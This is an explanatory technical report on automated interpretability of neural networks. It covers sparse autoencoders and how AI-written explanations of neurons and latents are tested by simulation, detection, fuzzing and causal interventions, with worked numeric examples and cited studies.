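# Automated search for verified explanations of neural networks

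## What is explained, and what counts as an explanation

Automated interpretability is the use of AI systems to work out what the parts of a neural network do. One AI model, the explainer, proposes a statement about some part of another network, the subject model. A program then runs experiments on the subject model to test the statement. The statement counts as a verified explanation if it passes stated tests on data that was not used to write it, though it is verified only relative to those tests. The subject model is usually a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers with access to such a model can read and change every number inside it, but they have no account of what the numbers stand for, because the model's internal mechanisms come from training rather than from a developer's design.

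### From text to numbers

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long. Each list then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result to it, so the list at any depth equals the original plus everything earlier layers have added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls this running total the residual stream and treats it as the channel through which the parts of the model exchange information. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list into a probability for each possible next token.

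Attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) do the adding. Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another. For each token, a head computes how well that token matches each of the tokens before it, turns the match scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions. For instance, a head might carry information about a sentence's subject to the position where a verb must agree with it. An MLP works on one position at a time, and its hidden units are the model's neurons.

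A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, sums the products and applies a simple rule to the sum. In a toy example from *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024), the inputs are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and the weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, which gives a sum of 0.666. The rule here, ReLU, keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero, so the neuron's output, called its activation, is 0.666. A neighbouring neuron with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92 gets a sum of about −3 from the same inputs, so its activation is zero. Researchers say a neuron fires on an input when its activation is well away from zero. Many recent models use a gated rule that also allows negative activations, and a neuron's positive and negative activations can occur on quite different inputs. Some researchers therefore explain each sign, or neuron pole, separately.

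The neuron affects the rest of the model by adding a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). The neuron's input weights are separate from this output vector, and the two need not have the same meaning.

To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers usually run the subject model over a large body of text, record the neuron's activation at every token, and keep the passages where it was highest. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) calls this method MaxAct. In most versions, the sample also includes some passages with weaker activations, and an explainer reads the whole set and describes what the passages share. The same method works for any unit, meaning any single thing being explained, whether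 a neuron, an attention head or one of the learned units described below. Its weakness is that the description depends on which texts the researchers happened to run.

### Why many researchers gave up on neurons

The inputs that activate a neuron most strongly often have nothing in common that a person can name. The standard example is a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that fires on both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Anthropic (2023) concluded from cases like this that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, even though it is the natural unit of the computation. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list two further reasons why researchers moved away from explaining models in terms of neurons: the way a model represents a concept seemed to change from layer to layer,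 and recalling a single fact seemed to involve many neurons at once.

The leading explanation of polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a model represents many more useful properties of text than it has neurons. It does this by representing each property as a direction, which is a particular pattern across all the neurons. If each property needed its own neuron, a layer of 1,000 neurons could represent only 1,000 properties, but a space of 1,000 dimensions has room for far more than 1,000 directions that are nearly at right angles to one another. These directions interfere slightly, which does little harm as long as few of them are active together. Each neuron takes part in many directions, so the examples that activate it most strongly seem unrelated. Researchers call a direction or learned unit a feature when they take it to represent one property of the input.

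Superposition is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even in networks with enough neurons for each feature to have its own, and that the method researchers use to separate features can return tidy-looking features where no superposition exists. In late 2026, Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, and Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argued that most neurons are interpretable. For several years before that, much of the field acted as if the hypothesis were true and looked for units of explanation other than neurons.

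### How a sparse autoencoder works

The main tool was the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Researchers train this second, much simpler network to rewrite the subject model's internal activity as a sum of a few active units from a large set. Each unit is called a latent and has its own direction.

An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes the list of numbers at some point in the subject model and computes an activation for every latent, much as a layer of neurons would. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its activation and adds up the results, which should come out close to the original list. Training minimises the sum of two quantities:

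loss = (squared reconstruction error) + λ × (sum of the latents' activations)

The reconstruction error is the distance between the original list and the rebuilt one. The other term, the sparsity rule, adds a penalty of λ for each unit of activation, which pushes the SAE to leave most latents at zero. The formula assumes that every direction has length one; otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening its directions to compensate.

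A made-up case with two numbers and three latents shows the trade. Let the activity be (3, 4.5), and let the latents have these directions and encoder scores:

| Latent | Direction | Encoder score | Activation after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 3 − 4.5 = −1.5 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | 4.5 − 3 − 2 = −0.5 | 0 |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4.5 − 0.4 = 5 | 5 |

Only C is active. The decoder multiplies C's direction by 5 and returns (3, 4), which is off by 0.5 in the second coordinate, a squared error of 0.25. With λ at 0.2, the loss is 0.25 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.25. The SAE could have rebuilt the activity perfectly by setting A to 3 and B to 4.5, but the loss would then have been 0.2 × 7.5 = 1.5. So training favours a slightly wrong account with one latent over an exact one with two.

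Real SAEs involve the same trade-off between readability and reconstruction error on a much larger scale. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On an average token, fewer than 300 latents were active. The latents did seem easier to read than neurons. When the team inspected 50 of each at random, the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts, and the latents did so much less. The latents also did not simply duplicate individual neurons, since for 82 percent of those sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3. However, the team reports only that the reconstructions captured at least 65 percent of the variance in the layer's original activity, so the latents could have left up to 35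 percent of it unexplained.

### Explanations as sources of predictions

In this report, an explanation is a statement about a unit or a behaviour from which predictions about the model follow. "This neuron is about time" is too vague to qualify, because it is hard to say what would count against it. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) show how to read an ordinary description as a testable claim. GPT-4 had described a neuron in the older language model GPT-2 XL as "days of the week", and they took this to mean that the neuron fires on all inputs that mention a day of the week and on no others. The neuron did fire on "Wednesday", but the description was partly wrong, since the neuron failed to fire in a sentence about Thursday and fired in one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

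Many descriptions are too vague to test as written. One of GPT-4's reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which does not make clear whether question marks count. More than 30 percent of the descriptions in the same collection contain the words "related to". A tester has to decide what such a phrase includes before running an experiment, so the result depends partly on that decision.

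Explanations also differ in whether they cover what makes a unit fire (input-side) or what its firing causes in the rest of the model and in the generated text (output-side). The usual way to check an output-side explanation is steering, which means forcing the unit to be active and watching what the model then writes.

An explanation of what activates a unit may not describe how the unit affects the model's output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) examined latent 9508 in layer 8 of Gemma-2, an open language model from Google. The latent fires on the word "primary" in its various spellings, and this input-side explanation fits very well. Of the tokens that activated the latent most, 82 percent were among the 20 that its own direction points to in the model's vocabulary. Forcing the latent on at low or medium strength had no useful effect. At high strength, the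 model wrote "school" over and over, as though the previous word had been "primary". The latent marks that "primary" has just occurred and does not make the model write that word. A latent in layer 22 showed the reverse pattern. Forcing it on at the right strength produced fluent sentences about hair, although none of the tokens that activated it most matched the hair words that its direction points to.

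The same pattern holds in a larger sample. Arad and colleagues scored 100 latents per layer in two sizes of Gemma-2 and rarely found one with both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high in the first half of the model, output scores were high in the last third, and both were low in between. Both scores rely on lists of single tokens, so a low score may only mean that no such list captures what the latent does. An example in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) suggests a reason for this arrangement. It describes a latent that causes the model to write words to do with reputation but has no simple description in terms of inputs. To describe its inputs, an explainer would have to approximate everything the model computes up to that point, whereas its effect is easy to spot.

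Sometimes a reader needs to know both which inputs activate a unit and how it affects the output to see what it is for. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that fires on text about business competition and pushes the model towards the word "war". Together, these facts suggest trade wars and bidding wars, which neither would alone. The team also compared input-side and output-side descriptions of 100 latents, using only descriptions that had passed both an input-side and an output-side test. The two descriptions were similar in 41 percent of cases and had no clear relation in 13 percent. In the rest, one broadened or completed the other. So a label based on the inputs that activate a unit most strongly can pass both tests and still leave out part of what the unit does.

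The remaining kind of explanation describes how units together produce a behaviour. It is usually a circuit, a set of units and connections that carry out one task inside the model. The best-known example uses two attention heads to continue a repeated sequence. If a rare surname has followed "Mrs" once in a text, the model will tend to predict it the next time "Mrs" appears. One head records at each position which token came just before. At the second "Mrs", the other head finds the earlier position recorded as following "Mrs" and copies the token there into the prediction. The task needs both heads, and even an accurate list of labels for single units would not show that they work together. A correct circuit can still be incomplete since, as Barez and colleagues note, the model may have other routes to the same behaviour.

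### Why people want machines to do it

Explaining a single latent can take several experiments. Templeton and colleagues studied one that fired on a misspelled variable name in Python code. They found that it also fired on bugs in two other programming languages and on division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. When they forced it on while the model read correct code, the model produced an imaginary error message. They concluded that the latent represents a broad range of errors in code, and they suspected that many other latents represent further kinds. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) gives neuron counts of about 458,000 for Llama 3 8B, 348,000 for Gemma 3 4B and 352,000 for Olmo 3 7B, all small models. At an hour per neuron, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 229 years for the Llama model alone. The largest of the three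 SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet had some 12 million latents that ever fired, which would take 6,000 years at the same rate.

### Three meanings of an exhaustive search

Machines can work through such numbers, and people sometimes call the result an exhaustive search for explanations, a phrase that can mean three very different things.

A search for explanations can cover every unit of a model. By 2023, researchers at OpenAI had used GPT-4 to write explanations for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* extended the approach to the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). "Every unit" is better defined for neurons than for latents, because the model's architecture fixes the list of neurons, while the list of latents depends on the SAE. Templeton and colleagues found that one latent for San Francisco in their smallest SAE corresponded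 to two in the next and eleven in the largest. Even the largest SAE had latents for only about 60 percent of London boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet, the model it was trained on, could name them all.

No search has covered every candidate explanation of a unit, and none will, because there is no limit to the sentences one could write about a neuron. Existing searches choose among a handful. The research group Transluce had an explainer write several descriptions of each neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 and kept the one that best predicted the neuron's activations. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put those descriptions through an input-side test, 89.8 percent passed, compared with 85.6 percent of descriptions written in a single attempt. More candidates help, but the chosen description is only the best of those the explainer wrote.

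A search can also be exhaustive in the sense that it covers every input on which an explanation might fail. This is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10^47 different texts of just ten tokens. Huang and colleagues make the same point about meaning. "Years between 2000 and 2003" covers the string "2001" but also "the year before 2002" and endless other ways of naming those years, so any test can use only a finite sample. A sample can miss a lot. In some SAEs for Gemma-2, up to 29 percent of latents had never fired on any text in the reference dataset, and researchers had classed them as dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 of these and built prompts from the tokens that each latent promotes or suppresses. The prompts activated 62 percent of the latents on the residual stream and 9 percent of those on MLP layers. Many of the successful prompts were just a start-of-text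 marker and a single token.

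## How an explanation is tested against the model

No test can cover every input, so a tester chooses a sample of text and compares what the explanation predicts for it with what the subject model does. Usually another AI model, the judge, makes the predictions from the explanation and the text, without seeing the unit. Tests differ in what they ask the judge to predict and in which passages they include, and both choices affect which mistakes the test finds.

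### Too broad and too narrow

An explanation can cover too many inputs or too few. EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, gives the example of a latent that fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow.

To put numbers on this, count a hit when an input fits the explanation and the unit fires. Count a false alarm when the input fits but the unit stays silent, and a miss when the unit fires on an input that does not fit. Then:

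precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)

recall = hits / (hits + misses)

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Precision is low when the explanation is too broad, and recall is low when it is too narrow. F1 is high only if both are high.

Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 passages contain "stop" once each. The word follows "don't" in 60 of them and "won't" in 40, so the latent fires on 100 passages.

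| Explanation | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 100 | 900 | 0 | 10% | 100% | 0.18 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 60 | 0 | 40 | 100% | 60% | 0.75 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 1 |

By F1, the broad explanation is much worse than the narrow one. Several common tests rank them the other way round.

### Simulation

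OpenAI's researchers introduced simulation in 2023 to score their explanations of GPT-2 XL. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure. The judge reads the explanation and a passage, and predicts the unit's activation at every token. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

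Here a is the real activation at a token, p is the judge's prediction, a bar marks an average, and the sums run over all tokens in the sample. A score of 1 means the predictions increase exactly linearly with the activations, and 0 means they have no linear relation. The judge does not need to get the scale right, since multiplying every prediction by the same positive number leaves r unchanged.

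Most units fire rarely, so a small random sample might contain no firings. OpenAI's team therefore scored each neuron on ten passages, five drawn from those with the highest activations and five drawn at random. Researchers call this top-and-random sampling.

With so few random passages, simulation rarely catches an explanation that is too broad. In the illustration above, 0.9 percent of passages contain a "stop" on which the latent doesn't fire. The chance that at least one of five random passages does so is 1 − (1 − 0.009)⁵, or about 4 percent. In the other 96 percent of cases, a careful judge would give the broad explanation a perfect score. Huang and colleagues made this argument with a neuron that fires only on "2000" and an explanation that also covers "2001". OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports a real case, in which a unit fired at the end of "don't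 stop" or "can't stop" but an explanation covering every "stop" still scored well. The narrow explanation does lose marks in simulation, because the judge predicts silence wherever "won't stop" appears among the top passages.

The correlation also hides what the judge got right. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, splits it into two parts:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

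The term r_w measures how well the predictions track real activations within each passage, and r_b measures how well they match the passages' average activations. η² is the share of the variation in real activations that lies between passages rather than within them, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. A judge that can tell active passages from inactive ones, but not which tokens matter, can score as high as η. Chen calculated an average η of 0.288 for 400 of OpenAI's GPT-2 XL neurons. GPT-4, as the judge, had scored only 0.160 on the same passages, so its score does not show that it located the right tokens. Reporting r_w separately would show whether it did.

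### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation is also expensive, because it needs a prediction for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* estimates the cost of scoring 100,000 latents on 100 passages each, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. The cheaper form of simulation would cost about $3,600, compared with $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing.

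In detection, the judge reads the explanation and a few whole passages, and picks out those on which the unit fires. EleutherAI used 50 firing passages per latent, from the weakest activations to the strongest, and 20 silent passages drawn at random. The usual score is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of firing passages judged correctly + share of silent passages judged correctly)

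Random guessing scores 0.5. Detection includes weak activations, which simulation on top passages leaves out, but it also barely penalizes explanations that are too broad. With 100 firing and 100 random silent passages from the illustration, a careful judge using the broad explanation misclassifies only about one silent passage and scores 0.995, while the narrow explanation scores 0.80. Detection also doesn't test whether the judge can identify which word matters.

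Fuzzing tests whether an explanation identifies the right tokens. The tester marks tokens in each passage, and the judge decides whether they are the ones the explanation describes. In EleutherAI's version, the latent fires in every passage, but in two out of every seven the tester marks randomly chosen wrong tokens. Other versions put the wrong marks in passages where the latent doesn't fire. The narrow explanation fails because the judge rejects a correct mark on "stop" after "won't". The broad one passes easily because "stop" is the right token in every passage where the latent fires.

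Running both tests is useful because their results can disagree. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes a latent whose explanation, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The judge could recognise the right kind of word when it was marked, such as "is", but the explanation was too vague about context for the judge to identify which of the many passages containing such verbs would activate the latent.

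The evidence on fuzzing is mixed. In the same paper, people's ratings of 81 explanations agreed best with fuzzing scores (rank correlation 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection). But EleutherAI's team also looked at individual cases and found that the judge was very bad at rejecting wrong marks, even though the marks were on random words.

Fuzzing data can also reveal the correct answer through the number of marks in a passage. Chen studied results for 500 latents of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a public website of explanations. The program that built the tests put an average of 3.6 marks on passages where the latent was silent and 1.9 on passages where it fired. Chen wrote a rule that counts the marks and labels a passage "silent" if the count matches the number used for silent passages. This rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.969 without using the explanation or the text,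 compared with 0.838 for the AI judges.

The judges may not have used the cue. When Chen gave both kinds of passage matching marks, the rule did no better than guessing, but the score of the one original judge that Chen could rerun hardly changed. Still, if a rule that ignores the explanation can beat a judge's score, that score is weak evidence that the explanation is right. Chen proposes reporting the best such rule's score beside every judge's score, and repeating the test with explanations shuffled between units. When the explanations are shuffled, a judge that really uses them should do no better than the rule.

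### Writing new text from the explanation

In input synthesis, an AI model writes new texts that fit the explanation, and the tester runs the subject model on them to see whether the unit fires. EleutherAI asks for ten texts and counts how many work. SASC, another method that Atkinson and Feucht describe, compares average activations:

score = (average on the new texts − average on unrelated text) / standard deviation of the activation

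This test comes close to measuring precision directly. The broad explanation scores poorly if the writing model uses "stop" in the same contexts as ordinary text does, because only one text in ten will make the latent fire. The narrow explanation gets a perfect score, because every text with "don't stop" makes the latent fire and the test doesn't check the firings that the explanation leaves out. But EleutherAI warns that the writing model may write only sentences with "don't", in which case the broad explanation would also pass.

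When EleutherAI tried the test on 300 explanations, a significant fraction failed to produce texts that made the latent fire. This can happen even when an explanation describes a concept well, because the latent may fire on only some texts containing that concept. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured this inconsistency separately, without using explanations, in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They showed a language model 15 snippets on which a latent fired, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of those made the latent fire. They tested an SAE with about a million latents, trained on the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2. Of 1,347 latents that had scored at least 0.9 on an automated interpretability test, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer.

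Bad imitations do not seem to explain the failures. Human raters who did not know where the texts came from called 79 percent of the failed imitations indistinguishable from the originals, compared with just 83 percent of texts on which the latent did fire. So about 6 percent of the latents that looked easy to explain did not reliably detect what they seemed to detect. The true share may be higher, because Tian and colleagues had already excluded most of the SAE's latents as too rare or too dependent on long context.

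To measure recall as well as precision, a tester must also search for firings that the explanation does not cover. Huang and colleagues did this in 2023 in an early audit of OpenAI's explanations. For precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and put them into sentences. For recall, they searched a large body of text for tokens on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 decide whether each one fit the explanation. They sampled 300 neurons from the top 0.6 percent of the collection, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8. Average precision was 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56.

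When the team paired neurons with random explanations, F1 was zero, so the real explanations carried information. But even among the best-scoring neurons, half of the firings fell outside the explanation. Explanations with higher simulation scores did not have higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1), although all the scores lay in a narrow range, which weakens any correlation. These figures are old, but the simulation score still has this weakness wherever testers use small top-and-random samples.

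### Rare units and near-misses

According to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, most SAE latents are active in less than 0.1 percent of the text. When a unit fires rarely, its explanation can score well on a balanced test, which uses equal numbers of firing and silent passages, even if most of its positive predictions on ordinary text are wrong. Suppose a unit fires on 100 of 100,000 passages, and predictions from its explanation are right 95 percent of the time on both firing and silent passages. The explanation would score 0.95 on a balanced test. Across all 100,000 passages, the predictions would correctly flag 95 firing passages but wrongly flag 4,995 of the 99,900 silent ones, so under 2 percent of the 5,090 positive predictions would be correct.

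Accuracy on a balanced test is therefore weak evidence for an explanation of a rare unit. The false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1 percent for half of the positive calls to be correct, and a test with 100 random silent passages cannot establish a rate that low. If the rate were 1 percent, fewer than one positive call in eleven would be correct, yet the judge would still classify all 100 silent passages correctly more than a third of the time.

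Adding more random text improves the test only slowly, because most of it is unrelated to the explanation and the judge can easily reject it. Near-misses are harder to reject. These are passages that resemble the ones on which the unit fires but leave it silent, such as "please stop" or "the bus stop". The judge can reject a near-miss only if the explanation is specific enough to exclude it. Suppose the tester replaces the 100 random silent passages in the detection test with 100 silent passages that contain "stop". Using the broad explanation, the judge now misclassifies all of them, and the explanation's score drops from 0.995 to 0.5, the level of guessing, while the narrow explanation's score stays at 0.80.

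EleutherAI proposed finding near-misses automatically by taking passages that activate a latent with a similar direction. The tester has to check that the original latent is inactive on these passages, since similar latents sometimes activate together. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests each latent on up to 50 random inactive passages and up to 50 near-misses, and reports the two scores separately. Separate reporting is sensible because a sample full of near-misses does not show how often the explanation would fail on ordinary text.

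Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes another way to get near-misses. A language model writes two sentences that are as alike as possible, except that only one involves a given concept, such as photosynthesis or sarcasm. The judge then predicts which of the two makes a latent fire. The team built this test after noticing that a "flower" latent might fire on a description of one flower but not another. A companion test gives the judge one passage and two latents, and asks which latent the passage activates. In both tests the judge works from passages on which the latents fired, without a written explanation, so a poor result is evidence of a problem with the latent or the judge, not with an explanation.

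### Which measures notice a wrong explanation

The choice of score matters as much as the choice of passages. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 measures by deliberately damaging correct explanations. For each unit, taken from an image or language model, they started with labels showing which inputs contained the concept that the unit detects. In the missing-labels test, they deleted half of the positive labels at random to imitate an explanation that is too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they added as many wrong positive labels as there were right ones to imitate an explanation that is too broad. A sound measure should give the damaged version a lower score. A measure passed if the score dropped by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90 percent of units in every test.

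| Measure | Units whose score fell with labels missing | Units whose score fell with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, ordinary sample | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |

Only five measures passed: correlation on an ordinary sample, F1, cosine similarity, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve. AUC, a common measure in detection tests, failed when the team added labels.

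Most of the failures come from units that rarely fire. If a unit fires on 100 of 100,000 inputs, adding 100 false positives to a perfect explanation of it lowers precision from 1 to 0.5 and F1 to 0.67. Balanced accuracy drops only to 0.9995, because the 100 errors are a small fraction of the 99,900 inputs on which the unit doesn't fire. On units that fire on more than a tenth of inputs, every measure except recall detected the extra labels.

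The results were almost the same when the team replaced the random wrong labels with a more realistic mistake, an overly broad category such as "animals" for a neuron that detects dogs. They also checked how well each measure picked out the correct explanation from a list of wrong ones, for neurons whose function they knew. Correlation on an ordinary sample did best, scoring 0.88 out of 1, while the same formula on a top-and-random sample scored 0.66. However, an ordinary sample needs many thousands of passages to include enough firings of a unit that fires one time in a thousand, and the judge has to read them all.

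Oikarinen and colleagues point out a related problem with input synthesis. Testers compare the synthesized texts with ordinary passages and assume that none of the ordinary passages contain the concept, although some do. Measures that allow for this kind of error also fail to penalize explanations that are too narrow.

### How much the scores vary

A suitable measure is still of little use if its results vary each time. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored SAE latents in two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They report the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from consistent differences between latents. A value of 1 means every latent keeps its score when the procedure changes, while a value near 0 means the scores are mostly noise. Estimates can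 fall slightly below 0 by chance. The table gives the value for Pythia first and then for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of firing passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Body of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

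Detection was the most stable method overall. When the team paraphrased the explanations without changing their meaning, simulation and detection scores stayed fairly stable, as they should, but fuzzing scores did not. This seems at odds with fuzzing's good agreement with human ratings in the other team's study, though the two teams used different models, judges and samples.

Scores for individual latents changed so much between draws of passages that none of these tests is reliable for a single latent on a single draw. For simulation and detection, the ten highest-scoring latents on one draw overlapped with the ten highest-scoring on another about as much as expected by chance. Some of the variation between bodies of text may be real, since a latent can be specific to one kind of text, such as computer code. But scores were also unstable between two collections of general web text. Average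 scores over many latents varied less, but van der Ben and colleagues warn against using them to compare SAE designs across papers, because differences in procedure accounted for more of the variation than differences in design.

### Testing what the unit does

All of these tests concern what makes a unit fire. To test what the unit does to the model's output, the tester has to change the unit.

OpenAI's team proposed ablation scoring, which starts from the judge's predictions in a simulation test. The tester replaces the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones, runs the rest of the model and measures how much the output changes:

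ablation score = 1 − (output change with predicted activations) / (output change with the neuron fixed at its average)

The output change is the difference between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the replacement, measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. A score of 1 means the predictions work as well as the real neuron, and 0 means they are no better than a constant. Because computing this score requires running the subject model again for every explanation, the team mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

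Explanations of a neuron's strongest activations may do poorly on such a test. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, switched off the neurons of an image classifier one at a time and measured how its predictions changed. On average, the 100 images that activated a neuron most, out of 50,000, accounted for only 1.5 percent of its total effect, and the top tenth of images accounted for 31 percent. The proportions may differ in language models.

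Steering tests an explanation of the unit's effect. In the version in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, the subject model writes one continuation of a prompt as usual and another with the unit forced on. The judge reads each text, and the score is how much more probable it finds the explanation after the steered one:

score = average of [log P(explanation | steered text) − log P(explanation | normal text)]

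Any unit becomes easy to explain if the tester pushes it so hard that the model repeats one word. The team therefore compares units only at equal push strength, which they measure by how far the push shifts the model's next-token probabilities. Latents with poor fuzzing scores tended to have slightly better steering scores, which fits the earlier example of the reputation latent.

Huang and colleagues used a stricter test, the interchange intervention, which replaces a neuron's activation with the one it had on another input. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model answers 2024. The tester runs the model on this prompt again, but gives the neuron the value it had on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001. The team ran such tests for numbers, verbs, times and places, choosing which neurons to swap by GPT-4's explanations, by how closely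 their activations followed the relevant words, or at random. Neurons chosen by explanation did about as well as random ones on most tasks, and somewhat better only for numbers. Those chosen by their activations did far better. The team could therefore identify neurons that the tasks depended on, but the explanations were a poor guide to finding them.

However, the team found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer, even when that neuron clearly tracked the relevant words. The answer changed only when they swapped hundreds of neurons together. If a causal test on one unit is negative, the explanation may be wrong, or the unit may be one of many that produce the answer together, and the test alone is not enough to determine which.

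## Labelling every unit in one pass

Until about 2025, researchers got most of their explanations by one-pass labelling, in which an explainer reads a fixed set of examples and describes what they share, with no further experiments. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect the passages on which each unit fired most strongly.
2. Show some of these passages to the explainer, with the activations marked, and ask for a short description.
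3. Score the description on other passages, usually by simulation or detection.
4. Store the description, its score and the passages in a database.

A program can do this for hundreds of thousands of units in parallel, because no unit's label depends on any other's. But the explainer cannot test its guesses. If all the passages it is given contain "don't stop", it cannot check whether "won't stop" would also make the unit fire. For careful work, some researchers have since turned to agents that can run such checks, as Tigges and colleagues did for the neuron descriptions they published in November 2026. One-pass labels are still used, mostly to search a model for units worth a closer look.

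### GPT-4 on the neurons of GPT-2

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI set the pattern by having GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. They ran GPT-2 XL over 60,000 short passages and, for each neuron, gave GPT-4 a few of the passages that activated that neuron most. GPT-4 read each passage as a list of tokens, each with an activation between 0 and 10. The team scored GPT-4's descriptions by simulation.

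The vast majority of neurons scored poorly. OpenAI reported more than 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8, well under 1 percent of the total, and most of those were not very interesting. Cammarata, who had the original idea for the project, later said that about 1.7 percent of neurons were interpretable "by our most generous measure", which would be about 5,200 neurons.

A low score can mean that a neuron has no short description or that GPT-4 failed to find one, and there was evidence for both. Human explanations scored better than GPT-4's, and more capable explainers did better than weaker ones, so the method was clearly missing better explanations. Scores also rose when GPT-4 proposed counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing how the neuron responded to them, an early step towards later agents. On the other hand, scores fell sharply as the subject model got larger,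 and other directions in the same layer were much easier to describe than neurons.

The team found those directions by starting from random ones, as Atkinson and Feucht describe. GPT-4 explained a direction, the program adjusted the direction to bring its activations closer to what the explanation predicted, and the cycle repeated. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Because the procedure adjusts each direction to fit its explanation, a high score was to be expected, and it doesn't show that the model uses those directions.

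### Transluce and the comparison with a human expert

A year later, Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce got much higher scores in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024). They labelled all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, and described each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. They drew passages from a million chat conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text, and split them into separate sets for writing descriptions, choosing among them and final testing. They also replaced OpenAI's columns of numbers with highlighted tokens, which gave better descriptions.

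Most of the improvement came from writing many descriptions and keeping the best. One neuron in the model's last layer fired on passages containing strings such as "NOTABUG" and the Italian word "stabilito". The explainer wrote five descriptions of it. One about stability and reliability scored 0.08, one about official documentation scored 0.01, and one about capital letters scored 0.28. The best one listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", and scored 0.86. If the explainer had written only one description, any of the five could have ended up in the database.

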